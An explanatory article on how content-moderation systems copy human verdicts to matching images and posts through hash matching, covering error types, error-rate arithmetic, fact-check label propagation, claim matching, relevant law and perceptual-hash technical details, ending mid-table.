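# How errors spread when automated systems copy human verdicts to similar content

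## How one human verdict is copied to many items

Hash matching finds copies of images, videos and texts that a person has already judged, so that the copies get the same treatment. For example, a moderator decides that a photograph breaks the law or a website's rules. Software reduces the photograph to a short code, called a fingerprint or "hash", and stores it. The software then computes codes for other photographs on the site and applies the moderator's decision wherever the codes match. One decision can settle thousands of cases this way, so a moderator's mistake can be repeated thousands of times.

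An original verdict is a person's judgment of one item. A copied verdict is the same judgment when software applies it to another item because the two match. The software compares new items against the bank, which is the stored collection of judged items or their fingerprints.

### From the reviewer to the removal

*Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes the process at Facebook. Human reviewers identify content that is eligible for banking. For banks that enforce the policy on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree before an item is added. Software converts the item into a hash and assigns it to a bank dedicated to one policy or part of a policy. Meta can set a bank to check images at upload, to act only on new posts, or to search posts already on the platform.

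What happens after a match depends on how Meta has set up that bank. The software may delete the post, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone because a reviewer banked the image as harmless. A bank can also show guidance to a reviewer who is looking at the post. Because the software copies "harmless" verdicts as well as harmful ones, an image wrongly banked as harmless is left up wherever the software matches it.

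Some matches have consequences beyond the post. American companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs, and NCMEC passes reports to the police. Users can also lose their accounts. Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced measures on 16 November under which services should ban people who share such material and stop them from returning (*Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

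Companies often act on verdicts made by another organisation. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes a list of more than 12.1 million hashes, which 78 companies had chosen to use by the end of 2025. NCMEC analysts review each item at least three times before its hash is added. Small sites can connect to such lists with free software such as Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which Clegg (2022) announced in *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool* as a way to find copies of images and videos and act on them "en masse". Coop, an open-source moderation tool, now builds on it. According to ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a page of Coop's documentation, a site can keep its own hash banks or draw on NCMEC's, fetching updates every five minutes by default, and can write a rule that sends each match to a queue for human review. A new entry, correct or not, can therefore reach other companies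 within minutes.

In some schemes the fingerprint enters the bank before any reviewer has judged the item. NCMEC's Take It Down service is for people who believe that explicit images of them from before they were 18 may be online. The software computes the hash on the person's own device, and NCMEC receives only the hash, which it passes to participating platforms. The service received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, covers a similar situation for intimate images in general in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). It classes a hash as "unverified" if nobody had established that the content was abusive by the time the hash entered the database. It asks the service to review the first item that matches such a hash, so the original verdict comes after the hash is banked.

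### What services use it for, and why

The best-known use is against child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that finds such material and works to have it taken down, held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*, and its staff grade every item "with human eyes". Companies share a database of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. GIFCT (2025) put the database's contents at 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with works that rights holders have registered, and made 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026). Content ID starts from an owner's claim rather than a moderator's ruling, but the copying works the same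 way. In fact-checking programmes like the one Meta has run with outside news organisations, a fact-checker rates one post false and software attaches the label to other posts with the same content.

The most obvious reason to copy verdicts is the volume of files. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Without matching, analysts would spend most of their time on files that a colleague had already seen.

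Software can also check an upload before any other user sees it, whereas users can only complain about content after seeing it. The British government promotes this advantage in its announcement, which says a platform can remove matching content "without anyone having to see it first". NCMEC says automatic matching also reduces the amount of duplicate abuse material its staff have to view and frees them to work on newer images, where a child may still be in danger. The IWF says the children in the pictures benefit when fewer people see those pictures, even if the viewers are trying to help.

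Regulators have started to insist on hash matching. The November measures would require pornography sites to use it against child sexual abuse material, and other platforms to use it against terrorist content. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to put protections in place for intimate images.

### What counts as the same item

How far a verdict spreads depends on what the software treats as a copy. The strictest approach uses a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the exact data in a file. Identical files get identical codes, and any change to a file produces an unrelated code. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* gives the example of a single altered pixel, which makes the picture count as a completely different image. For practical purposes, a match means the files are certain to be identical. But sites routinely resize and recompress uploads,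 and users crop pictures and add captions. A cryptographic hash will not find these altered copies, which are called near-duplicates.

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint designed so that items that look alike get equal or close values. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call this technique "soft" hashing, in contrast to "hard" hashing, which finds exact matches. The distance between two fingerprints is a measure of how much they differ, such as the number of bits that are different. The match threshold is the largest distance at which the software still treats two items as the same. The section on fingerprinting explains how the software computes these fingerprints.

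In a toy example with eight-bit fingerprints, a banked photograph has the value 10110010 and a recompressed copy has 10110110. They differ in one place, so the distance is 1. The copy matches if the match threshold is 2, but not if it is 0. A quite different picture might happen to have the value 10010011, which differs from the banked one in two places, so it would also match at a threshold of 2. This is a near-collision, because the pictures look different but their unequal fingerprints lie within the match threshold. If the fingerprints were equal, it would be a collision. Young and colleagues recommend checking potential matches by hand, partly because collisions happen.

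Perceptual hashing can also miss altered copies. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital-rights organisation, it can usually match an image with an added watermark but is likely to miss one with text laid over it. Not all tools use perceptual hashing for every type of media. Coop's documentation describes its fingerprints as perceptual and says that slightly modified content will still match, but for video it lists MD5, a cryptographic hash. A re-encoded video would therefore not match the original.

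### Three kinds of error

A copied verdict can be wrong because the original verdict was wrong. Suppose a reviewer mistakes a still from a feature film for a photograph of a real murder and banks it. The software then correctly matches the still wherever fans have posted it, and removes it every time. This is a mistaken original, a wrong first verdict that every correct match repeats. Meta made this error with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, which it removed from many users' pages after a reviewer banked it by mistake.

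In other cases the reviewer was right, but the system made a false match, meaning it matched two items that a person would call different. For example, if a bank contains the flag of a banned organisation, the system will remove a picture of a striped beach towel whose fingerprint falls within the match threshold.

The third kind is a misapplied verdict, one copied to a true match whose context or small differences call for a different verdict. The original judgment and the comparison can both be correct. For example, a reviewer rightly bans a video of a bombing that a user posted in praise of the attackers, and software then copies the ban to a newspaper's report on the victims that uses the same footage. Software can also wrongly attach a false-information label to a post that reproduces a faked photograph in order to expose it.

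The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that this last problem is inherent in hash matching, because a hash carries no information about why somebody posted an item. How much that matters depends on the subject. Publishing child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere regardless of context, so a true match is nearly always enough to act on. Publishing war footage or a copyrighted song can be legal depending on the context. For example, the uploader may have a licence to use the song.

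The three errors need different repairs. Taking the film still out of the bank stops its removals. Taking the flag out would save the towel but also let the real flag back in, so a stricter threshold or a human check is better there. Neither removing the entry nor tightening the threshold would help with the newspaper's video, since the entry is right and the distance may be zero, so a person has to look at the post.

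Complaint figures seldom allow this separation. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of that year's claims, and Van der Sar's summary for 2025 adds that uploaders won more than half of their disputes. A dispute might succeed because the registered owner did not actually own the work, the software confused two recordings, or the uploader had permission. It is also hard to infer much about the undisputed claims, since people with a strong case are presumably the most likely to object.

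### What copying does to the error rate

Suppose reviewers make 10,000 original verdicts and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. Software then copies each verdict to 500 other items. Assume that every item truly matches the original and appears in the same context. Of the 5 million copied verdicts, 100 × 500 = 50,000 are wrong. The error rate is still 1%, so by that measure copying has done no harm.

Copying groups the errors together, though. If people had judged all 5 million items separately, with the same 1% chance of a mistake each time, they would also have made about 50,000 mistakes, but a picture posted 500 times would have lost only about five of its copies. With copying, the picture loses all of its copies or none, so the 50,000 errors come in 100 blocks of 500, each with a single cause. This is much worse for the people affected than scattered errors, because everyone who tries to post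 a wrongly blocked picture fails, and posting it again does not help. The errors are easier to repair, at least in principle, because one correction to the bank fixes 500 of them.

Blocks also make the total number of errors less predictable. If the 5 million judgments were independent, the total would typically differ from 50,000 by about √(5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or roughly 220. With copying, only the 10,000 original judgments are independent. The number of wrong originals typically varies by about 10, and each counts 500 times, so the total varies by about 5,000. Two banks run with equal care can therefore have quite different numbers of errors.

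Software faults also cause blocks. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites Meta's report for the first quarter of 2022, in which the company said it had restored more than 413,000 pieces of content that a bug in its matching technology had wrongly flagged.

So far every verdict has had the same number of copies. Drop that assumption and the rate itself can move:

| Average copies of each wrong verdict | Average copies of each right verdict | Wrong copied verdicts | All copied verdicts | Error rate |
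|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 4,955,000 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 5,450,000 | 9.2% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in all three rows. In general, the error rate among copied verdicts is the share of original verdicts that are wrong, multiplied by the average number of copies per wrong verdict and divided by the average number of copies per verdict overall. The rate is therefore higher when the wrong verdicts are on widely shared items than when they are on obscure ones.

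Some items are copied far more than others. NCMEC's figures for 2025 work out to an average of about two reported copies per unique image and between three and four per unique video, yet imagery of one child's abuse has appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. It is less clear whether mistakes are more common among popular items. They might be, because news footage and political satire spread widely and are difficult to judge. But more people have a reason to appeal a verdict on a popular item, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it has an alert for banked content that goes viral. Either way, if just one of the 100 wrong verdicts in the example had 100,000 copies instead of 500, the error rate for the whole system would rise from 1% to 2.9%.

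## Deciding which verdicts can be copied

Some verdicts hold for every copy of an item, but others hold only for the post the reviewer saw, and copying those leads to misapplied verdicts however well the software matches. One test is whether the verdict would still be right if a stranger reposted the item a year later, with a different caption and for the opposite purpose. If it would, software can copy the verdict to every match. Otherwise, the verdict depended on something outside the item, such as the caption, the speaker, the purpose or the date.

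### Which kinds of content pass the test

Verdicts on child sexual abuse imagery can almost always be copied, even to a video that a user reposts out of anger at the abuser. Intimate images of adults are harder to judge, because nothing in the picture shows whether the person in it agreed to publication. A complaint from that person usually settles the question for every copy that other people have posted, but not for a copy on the person's own account.

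Copyright falls somewhere in the middle, because the uploader may have a licence or may be quoting a scene in a review. The length of the clip helps a little in identifying reviews, since few need the whole film. Terrorist propaganda is harder still, because journalists, historians and the group's opponents have good reasons to show it. The difficulty depends on the item, since news bulletins rarely show a full-length recruitment video, but most reports about a group show its flag.

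Fact-checks are at the far end. A fact-checker judges a claim, and the picture is often only one part of it.

News reports, satire and counter-speech (posts that reproduce hateful or extremist material in order to argue against it) are the hard cases. Their creators have to show the item to make their point, so the match is correct and often exact. A satirist may change only three words, and a newspaper may run a picture unchanged and express its disapproval only in the article underneath.

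Community Notes, the short corrections that users of X write and rate, give some idea of how many verdicts depend on more than the words of a post. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, used a language model to sort 961 English-language pairs of posts and notes from one week in May 2026. In 97 pairs, the note depended on who had posted, for example because the account was impersonating somebody. Another 398 notes depended on an attached image or video. The model was instructed to treat a note as transferable if it also corrected a general claim, so 97 probably undercounts the notes in which the poster's identity mattered.

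A verdict that fails the test can still be useful. Software can send its matches to a person instead of acting on them, as the section on what a match may trigger explains.

### How Facebook spread fact-checkers' labels

Despite these difficulties, Facebook copied fact-checks on a very large scale. Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) describes how the company did this with SimSearchNet, a neural network it had built to recognise near-exact duplicates. It was part of a system that checked every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram against databases, including ones of images that fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook could attach a warning label to matches, and it also reduced the distribution of content that fact-checkers had rated false.

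In April 2020, Facebook labeled about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on some 7,500 articles, an average of roughly 6,700 labels per article. The company reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a label did not go on to view the content, so a post labeled by mistake would lose most of its audience.

Facebook illustrated the risk with three pictures. Two carried the same misinformation, and one was a screenshot of the other. The third looked very similar, but its banner did not contain the false claim, so it should not have received a label.

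Pictures like these can make opposite claims because words take up so little of the image. Deleting "not" from a graphic that reads "This vaccine does not cause infertility" reverses the meaning but changes perhaps 1% of the pixels. Software that tolerates cropping and compression is likely to tolerate that change too.

SimSearchNet also missed copies. Columbia Journalism Review published a check by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, covering the first five days of October 2020. Facebook's ten American fact-checking partners had debunked more than 70 claims in that time. The researchers found over 1,100 posts on Facebook and Instagram that repeated them, and fewer than half had labels. More than 60% of the 51 posts about a supposed "Simpsons" scene of President Trump in a coffin had none. Adding a sticker, cropping the image or taking a screenshot was enough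 for a copy to go unlabelled. In a series of memes listing states that had supposedly dropped their mask rules, one version was missed because it had "Wyoming" where the original had "WY". The posts came from searches rather than a random sample, so the overall share with labels is only a rough guide.

The following month, Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) announced a successor, SimSearchNet++, which handled crops, blurs and screenshots better. It also added optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the words in an image into text, to check whether the text in two similar pictures matched. Facebook described the precision as extremely high but gave no error rate in either announcement.

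Other new systems looked for the same claim in a different form, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe". Facebook sent these looser matches to fact-checkers for review, so each could receive its own original verdict. This was sensible because, as the company itself warned, two posts about similar things can make very different claims.

### Authentic photographs behind false ones

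Copying a fact-check can also penalise the genuine photograph from which somebody made a fake. Suppose a news agency photographs a politician holding a sign, and a prankster changes the wording on the sign. A fact-checker rates the altered picture as doctored, and the platform stores its fingerprint for matching. The genuine photograph differs only in the wording, so its fingerprint probably lies within the match threshold. The software then labels the agency's own post as doctored. This error is more likely when the alteration is subtle.

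Comparing the words would catch this mistake, but it would not help if the forger had removed a bystander instead. Another possible fix is to bank the genuine photograph as harmless, as Meta does with some images. Both entries would then match the same uploads, so the software would need a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the closer match.

The problem is worse with Facebook's ObjectDNA, one of the systems behind the looser matching. It focuses on key objects in a picture and ignores the background, so it can recognise an object that somebody has cut out and placed in a new scene. But the genuine photograph also contains that object, so such a system would probably match the photograph too.

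A miscaptioned photograph is real, but its caption is false. Suppose somebody posts a picture of a 2015 flood and says it happened yesterday. If the platform adds the picture to its matching bank because of a fact-check, the same picture in a newspaper's original 2015 report will match at a distance of zero, and no threshold can separate the two. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), out-of-context images are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, studied misleading posts with images on X in seven languages and found that pictures giving a slanted version of the truth were among the most common types.

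Platforms have two reasonable ways to handle such a picture. They can copy the verdict "False" only to posts that repeat both the image and the false caption, because it is correct only beside that caption. Or they can reword the verdict to describe the picture alone. "This photograph shows a flood in 2015" is true on any post that uses the photograph, though it is redundant on the newspaper's report.

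### PixelMod and the words in the picture

In *PixelMod*, Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) measured how much the words inside an image help in matching it to others. Their system starts from an image that Twitter (now X) had already labelled and retrieves images whose PDQ fingerprints (256-bit perceptual hashes) differ from the original's by at most 90 bits. PDQ's developers suggest a much stricter limit of 32 bits. The system then uses OCR to extract the words from each candidate and discards those whose text has too little in common with the original's. This text check removes many bad matches, so the fingerprint limit can be looser, but the check does not apply if the original contains no words.

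In a test on images similar to 50 randomly chosen ones, 99.0% of PixelMod's matches were right and it found 97.9% of the true copies. PDQ alone, with a threshold of 32, was right in 99.2% of its matches but found only 79.8% of the copies. Several neural networks designed to recognise what a picture shows did much worse, because they treated any two pictures of Donald Trump or Joe Biden as similar. Fewer than half of the worst network's matches were right. These figures somewhat overstate how well PixelMod performs, because the researchers had chosen its settings on the same images.

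The researchers then applied the system to tweets about the 2020 American presidential election. They had 4,267 images from tweets that Twitter had labelled, but did not know whether Twitter had objected to the image or the text. Many of the images were generic cartoons and memes that accompanied a false statement. After checking by hand, the researchers kept only 959, or 22%. If they had kept the rest, the system would have flagged large numbers of unrelated tweets that used the same cartoons. This manual step probably prevented more errors than any later refinement of the matching.

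The 959 images led to 50,439 visually similar ones, of which 40,244 remained after their text was compared. The researchers checked the matches for 50 of the originals and found that 96 of 10,172 were wrong, slightly under 1%. They reported that the system missed 2.06% of the copies, but this figure seems to count the 96 wrong matches as successes. Without them, it is about 3%. Twitter had labelled only 521 of the 10,387 images in the reference set, or 5%.

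The 1% rate covers only false matches. Paudel and colleagues assumed that any image that looked like a misleading one and contained similar words was also misleading. If a journalist had posted a fake electoral map to debunk it, the post would have counted as a correct match. PixelMod reads the words in the image but not the tweet, where the journalist's explanation would be.

### What Meta and X do now

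Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States but continues it in other countries. In the replacement system, users write notes and other users rate them, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026. A note appears only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Meta has begun testing the system in 16 Latin American countries but does not yet publish notes there.

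When Meta's software finds identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, Meta asks the contributors who are rating the note whether it belongs on those posts too, and adds it only if enough of them agree. In effect, the contributors apply the test from the start of this section. This process does not copy notes from Instagram to Facebook. Mistakes harm the author less than they did under the old programme, because a note does not reduce the number of people who see the post. An author who objects can ask for another review, but the note stays up in the meantime.

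On X, a note about an image can also appear on other people's posts that contain the image, but a note about a post as a whole stays on that post. When the feature was introduced in 2023, Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* explained that experienced contributors could mark a note as being about the image rather than the post, and the note would then appear wherever the software recognised the same image. The company said that the matching was meant to "err on the side of precision" and would miss some copies. Social Media Today reported that the feature was later extended to videos. Arora and colleagues describe both image and video matching as current practice.

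AI systems now also write notes on X. According to X's draft developer documentation, the best-performing ones can write notes about images and videos. Such a note appears on matching posts only after raters agree that it is not specific to one post and would be helpful on every post with the same media.

It is unclear how completely the notes spread. ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts containing debunked claims about the Israel-Hamas conflict and found that about 80% had no note. Some images had a note in one tweet but not in another, although X had announced better matching partway through the period. These results are old, and more recent figures for images would be useful.

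### Matching written claims

Two text posts can make the same claim without sharing a phrase. Researchers call the search for such pairs claim matching. They usually consider two claims a match if the same evidence or fact-check could settle both.

This definition does not guarantee that the verdict carries over. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, discuss a pair of claims about the sitcom "Friends". One was that the show would stay on Netflix through 2019, and the other was that it would leave after the end of 2018. Human annotators counted this as a match because one article could deal with both. A system could safely copy a link to the fact-check from one claim to the other, but if one claim is false because the other is true, a "false" label copied between them will be wrong.

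Published scores need careful reading for a similar reason. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), the organisers' overview of a competition in finding earlier fact-checks for social media posts, reports that 31 teams took part in the final phase. Robertson and Liang (2025), in *NCL-AR at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, give the best scores as 96.0% when post and fact-check were in the same language and 85.9% when they could be in different ones. A system succeeded if the right fact-check was anywhere among the ten it returned, even if the other nine were irrelevant. That is fine for a fact-checker who can glance down a list, but the scores are a poor guide to what would happen if software attached the top result automatically.

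Accuracy on balanced test sets can mislead too. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga reached 96.9% on 1,000 pairs, half of which matched, but in practice most candidates do not match. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had people check 16,000 pairs that software had retrieved for their similar text, and only 16% were relevant. A second model therefore has to reject the rest. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B, a small language model, rejected between 75% and 94% of irrelevant pairs on average, depending on the instructions, and did best when it reasoned before answering.

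As a rough example of how those rates combine, suppose that 160 of 1,000 retrieved pairs are relevant and the model accepts all 160. If it rejects 94% of the other 840, it wrongly accepts about 50, so 24% of the accepted pairs are wrong. If it rejects only 75%, it wrongly accepts 210, and 57% of the accepted pairs are wrong.

Arora and colleagues saw the same drop with a much stronger model. They tried to reuse notes from X on posts that made the same claim on Bluesky, another social network. On a balanced set of 300 pairs, 96% of the matches that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted were right. They then ran the whole system on nearly 1.8 million Bluesky posts and checked a sample of 186 English-language matches. Even though they had excluded notes that depended on the author or on an image, only 135 of these matches (72.6%) were right.

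Some of the 51 errors are debatable. The two annotators at first disagreed on a quarter of the sample, and at least one of them had accepted 165 of the 186 matches. Other failures are clearer. In one example, the new post read "That guy is only sorry because he got caught", and the model matched "that guy" to the celebrity in the note, although nothing in the post identified him. In another, the note corrected a claim about today's temperature, but the new post was about tomorrow's forecast. A note can also become outdated if nobody updates it after a court ruling or a change in government policy.

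There is still a good case for reusing notes. Of the 340 claims in the main dataset, 140 appeared on Bluesky, and nearly half of the matching posts were published when a helpful note already existed. But if more than a quarter of the matches are wrong, a person should approve each one before the platform displays the note, or the platform should at least present the note as a suggestion.

### Where the law draws the line

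European law is meant to separate judging a post from copying the verdict to similar posts. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), Austrian courts had found a Facebook comment unlawful. It called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf", among other things. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much similar material those courts could order Facebook to remove, given that EU law bars governments from making a hosting company monitor everything its users post.

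The Court held that a national court can order the removal of identical content, whoever posts it. It can also order the removal of "equivalent" content, meaning posts whose message is essentially unchanged. An order covering equivalent content must specify what to look for, such as the person's name, and the wording must not differ so much that the company has to make an independent assessment. A judge therefore gives the original verdict, and the company can use automated tools to look for copies.

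This works well for a reworded insult but less well for a newspaper that quotes the insult in a report on the case, because the words are identical and only the purpose has changed. The ruling has no express exception for quotation, so the national judge has to address quotation when drafting the order. Careful drafting can help. The first Austrian order prohibited photographs of the politician only where the accompanying text made the same allegations, so the photographs could still be used with other text.

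The Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). It ruled that platforms cannot be required to block uploads if they would have to assess the content independently to know it was unlawful. It added that a filter that does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Parody and quotation are the obvious difficulties, and they still require human judgment.

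The American Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Act does not mention equivalent content, so this duty appears narrower than what an Austrian court could order.

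The Act does not define "known" or "identical". If "identical" means the same file, a cryptographic hash is enough, but if "identical" means the same picture, the company needs perceptual hashing. No court reviews the image first. The company has two days to decide whether the request is valid, relying largely on the complainant's statement that they did not consent. The Act protects companies that remove lawful images in good faith and does not require them to offer the uploader an appeal, so they have good reason to remove images in doubtful cases.

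The Act's criminal provisions exempt images of adults that are a matter of public concern, but its removal provisions do not. The company's reviewers must therefore decide whether a news report may keep such an image. They also decide what to do when a complainant has willingly posted the same picture on their own account, since that copy is identical too.

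## Fingerprinting items and setting the match threshold

A tight match threshold (a small distance) produces fewer false matches than a loose one but misses more altered copies. The number of each type of error depends largely on which features of a picture the perceptual hash keeps.

### How pHash works

pHash is a widely used perceptual hash and simple enough to follow in full. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used it to remove duplicates from a collection of images for training image generators. Their software computes each fingerprint in five steps:

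1. It converts the picture to greyscale.
2. It shrinks the picture to 32×32 pixels.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which turns the 1,024 pixel values into 1,024 numbers called coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly one wave pattern is present in the picture.
4. It keeps only the 8×8 block of coefficients for the broadest waves.
5. It finds the median of these 64 coefficients, then writes 1 for each coefficient above the median and 0 for each of the others.

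The distance between two fingerprints is the number of differing bits, from 0 to 64, known as the Hamming distance.

Apart from scaling factors, the coefficient for the wave pattern (u, v) is

F(u,v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/64] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/64]

where f(x,y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 31. F(0,0) measures overall brightness, and F(1,0) measures how much brighter the left side is than the right. Larger values of u and v correspond to finer stripes. Because pHash keeps only values from 0 to 7, it records the rough layout of light and dark and loses most texture and small lettering.

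The formula also shows which edits leave a pHash mostly unchanged. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes only F(0,0), because the other waves average out to zero. Raising the contrast multiplies the other coefficients, and normally the median, by the same number, so their bits stay the same. Compression mainly affects fine detail, which the hash doesn't use.

Mirroring, by contrast, reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd u, which is 32 of the 64. Since the median is usually close to zero, most of those bits change, and the mirrored copy is about as far from the original as an unrelated picture. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) reports an average distance of 31.4 bits between photographs and their mirror images.

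### How other fingerprints differ

PDQ, which Facebook made freely available in 2019, is similar to a larger version of pHash. It shrinks the picture to 64×64 pixels and keeps a 16×16 block of coefficients, which gives 256 bits (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023, *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*). PDQ also calculates a quality score from how much the brightness varies across the picture, so a site can exclude nearly blank images.

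PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash, is the standard tool for finding known child sexual abuse material, but outsiders cannot easily study it because Microsoft has not published its design. McKeown and Buchanan report that it appears to be based on edges in the image. Each fingerprint has 1,152 bits, usually treated as 144 numbers, and software compares the sizes of those numbers instead of counting the bits that differ.

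Apple designed NeuralHash to find the same kind of material and planned to release it in late 2021. It shrinks each picture to 360×360 pixels but keeps the colour. A neural network then turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a final step compresses the list to 96 bits. Apple trained the network to produce similar lists for pictures that look alike. Photographs of different people can still have the same NeuralHash, as the next section describes.

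SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) also uses a neural network, but one trained specifically to recognise altered copies. It describes each picture with a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and doesn't reduce the list to bits. Software compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and usually much lower if the pictures are unrelated. A higher threshold is therefore stricter, the reverse of a distance threshold.

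McKeown and Buchanan tested several hashes on 250,000 Flickr photographs. The table gives the average share of bits that each edit changed:

| Edit | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Cropping 5% from every side | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| Thin black border | 27% | 39% | 8% |
| Mirroring | 49% | 50% | 28% |

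The software directory pkg.go.dev gives PDQ's recommended limit as 31 bits, or 12% of the hash's length. At that limit, the average watermarked copy still matches, but the average cropped copy, which differs by about 83 bits, does not. The cropped copy would match under PixelMod's looser limit of 90 bits. PDQ probably does worse than pHash on crops because it keeps finer waves, which a small shift disturbs more.

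### What random bits would do

A best case for false matches treats the bits of two unrelated 64-bit fingerprints as independent coin tosses. Only one of the 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8×10¹⁹, possible patterns of agreement and disagreement has no differences, so unrelated fingerprints would be equal about once in 1.8×10¹⁹ pairs.

For a threshold of t bits, the chance of a match is the number of patterns with at most t differences, divided by 2⁶⁴:

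P(distance ≤ t) = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,t)] / 2⁶⁴

Here C(64,i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of 64. There are 64 ways to differ in one place, 2,016 ways to differ in two, and about 184 billion ways to differ in at most 10. At a threshold of 10, the chance is therefore about 1 in 100 million. At 16, it is about 1 in 26,000, so raising the threshold by six bits produces nearly 4,000 times as many false matches.

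pHash falls slightly short of even this ideal. It compares the coefficients with their median, which makes about half of the bits 1, so the bits cannot be fully independent. If every fingerprint has exactly 32 ones, the chance of a false match at a threshold of 10 rises to about 1 in 44 million.

### Why real pictures do worse

Many pictures share a similar layout, such as a bright sky at the top or a subject in the middle, so some bits usually have the same value. Suppose each bit has a usual value that it takes 70% of the time. Two unrelated pictures then agree on a given bit with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, instead of 0.5. At a threshold of 10, this raises the chance of a false match from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 175,000.

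Some bits in a fingerprint also tend to change together, so it contains less information than its length suggests. When McKeown and Buchanan compared 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs, the distances between NeuralHashes varied as much as they would if the hash had about 69 independent bits instead of 96. By the same calculation, pHash had about 59 independent bits out of 64, and PDQ about 243 out of 256.

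Those figures describe typical pairs, but false matches come from the closest ones. The closest pair of pHashes differed in only 6 bits. With random bits, a distance that small would occur about once in 200 billion pairs. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so this pair may have been two shots of the same scene. Other hashes had much clearer problems. Wavehash, for example, gave 5,527 of the million photographs the same fingerprint.

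Adding the same element to unrelated pictures also makes their fingerprints more similar. A thin black border reduced the average distance between the pHashes of unrelated pictures from 31.4 bits to 27.4. A shared watermark reduced the average distance less, but at least one of the 12.5 million watermarked pairs tested had identical fingerprints. News banners, meme templates and the frames around screenshots could have similar effects.

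Aubin and colleagues found groups of unrelated pictures that had nearly the same layout and whose pHashes differed by only one bit. One group had patterns of horizontal stripes. Another had a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. A third had a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card, each centred on a white background.

No threshold can separate every copy from every unrelated picture. The fingerprints of some true copies in the same collection differed by four bits, and those of flipped or cropped copies can differ as much as those of unrelated pictures. A threshold of 0 would separate the bee from the coffee mug, but it would also miss many real copies.

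### How many copies current methods find

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compares 35 fingerprinting methods for images, audio and video. It focuses on provenance records, which are signed statements of where a file came from. Uploading a file often strips out its record, and a service can use the fingerprint to find the record again. A false match attaches another file's record, which is much like copying a verdict to the wrong file. The authors work for a company that develops provenance software, but it did not develop any of the methods they tested.

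Their image registry, equivalent to a bank, held 98,985 photographs of products sold on Amazon. They altered 2,000 of these in 35 ways and looked up every version. They did the same with about 1,500 pictures that were not in the registry, using half of them to set the thresholds and the other half to check them.

The main threshold allowed one false match per 10 million pairs. Each lookup involved nearly 100,000 comparisons, so the threshold allowed about one false match per 100 lookups of unregistered pictures. A copy counted as found only if the closest match was the right picture and passed the threshold.

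| Method | Fingerprint | Copies found | Copies found with product variants left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer version of pHash | 256 bits | 49.2% | 0% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 49.5% | 21.4% |
| DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image network | 384 numbers | 61.2% | 19.2% |
| SSCD | 512 numbers | 71.2% | 21.7% |
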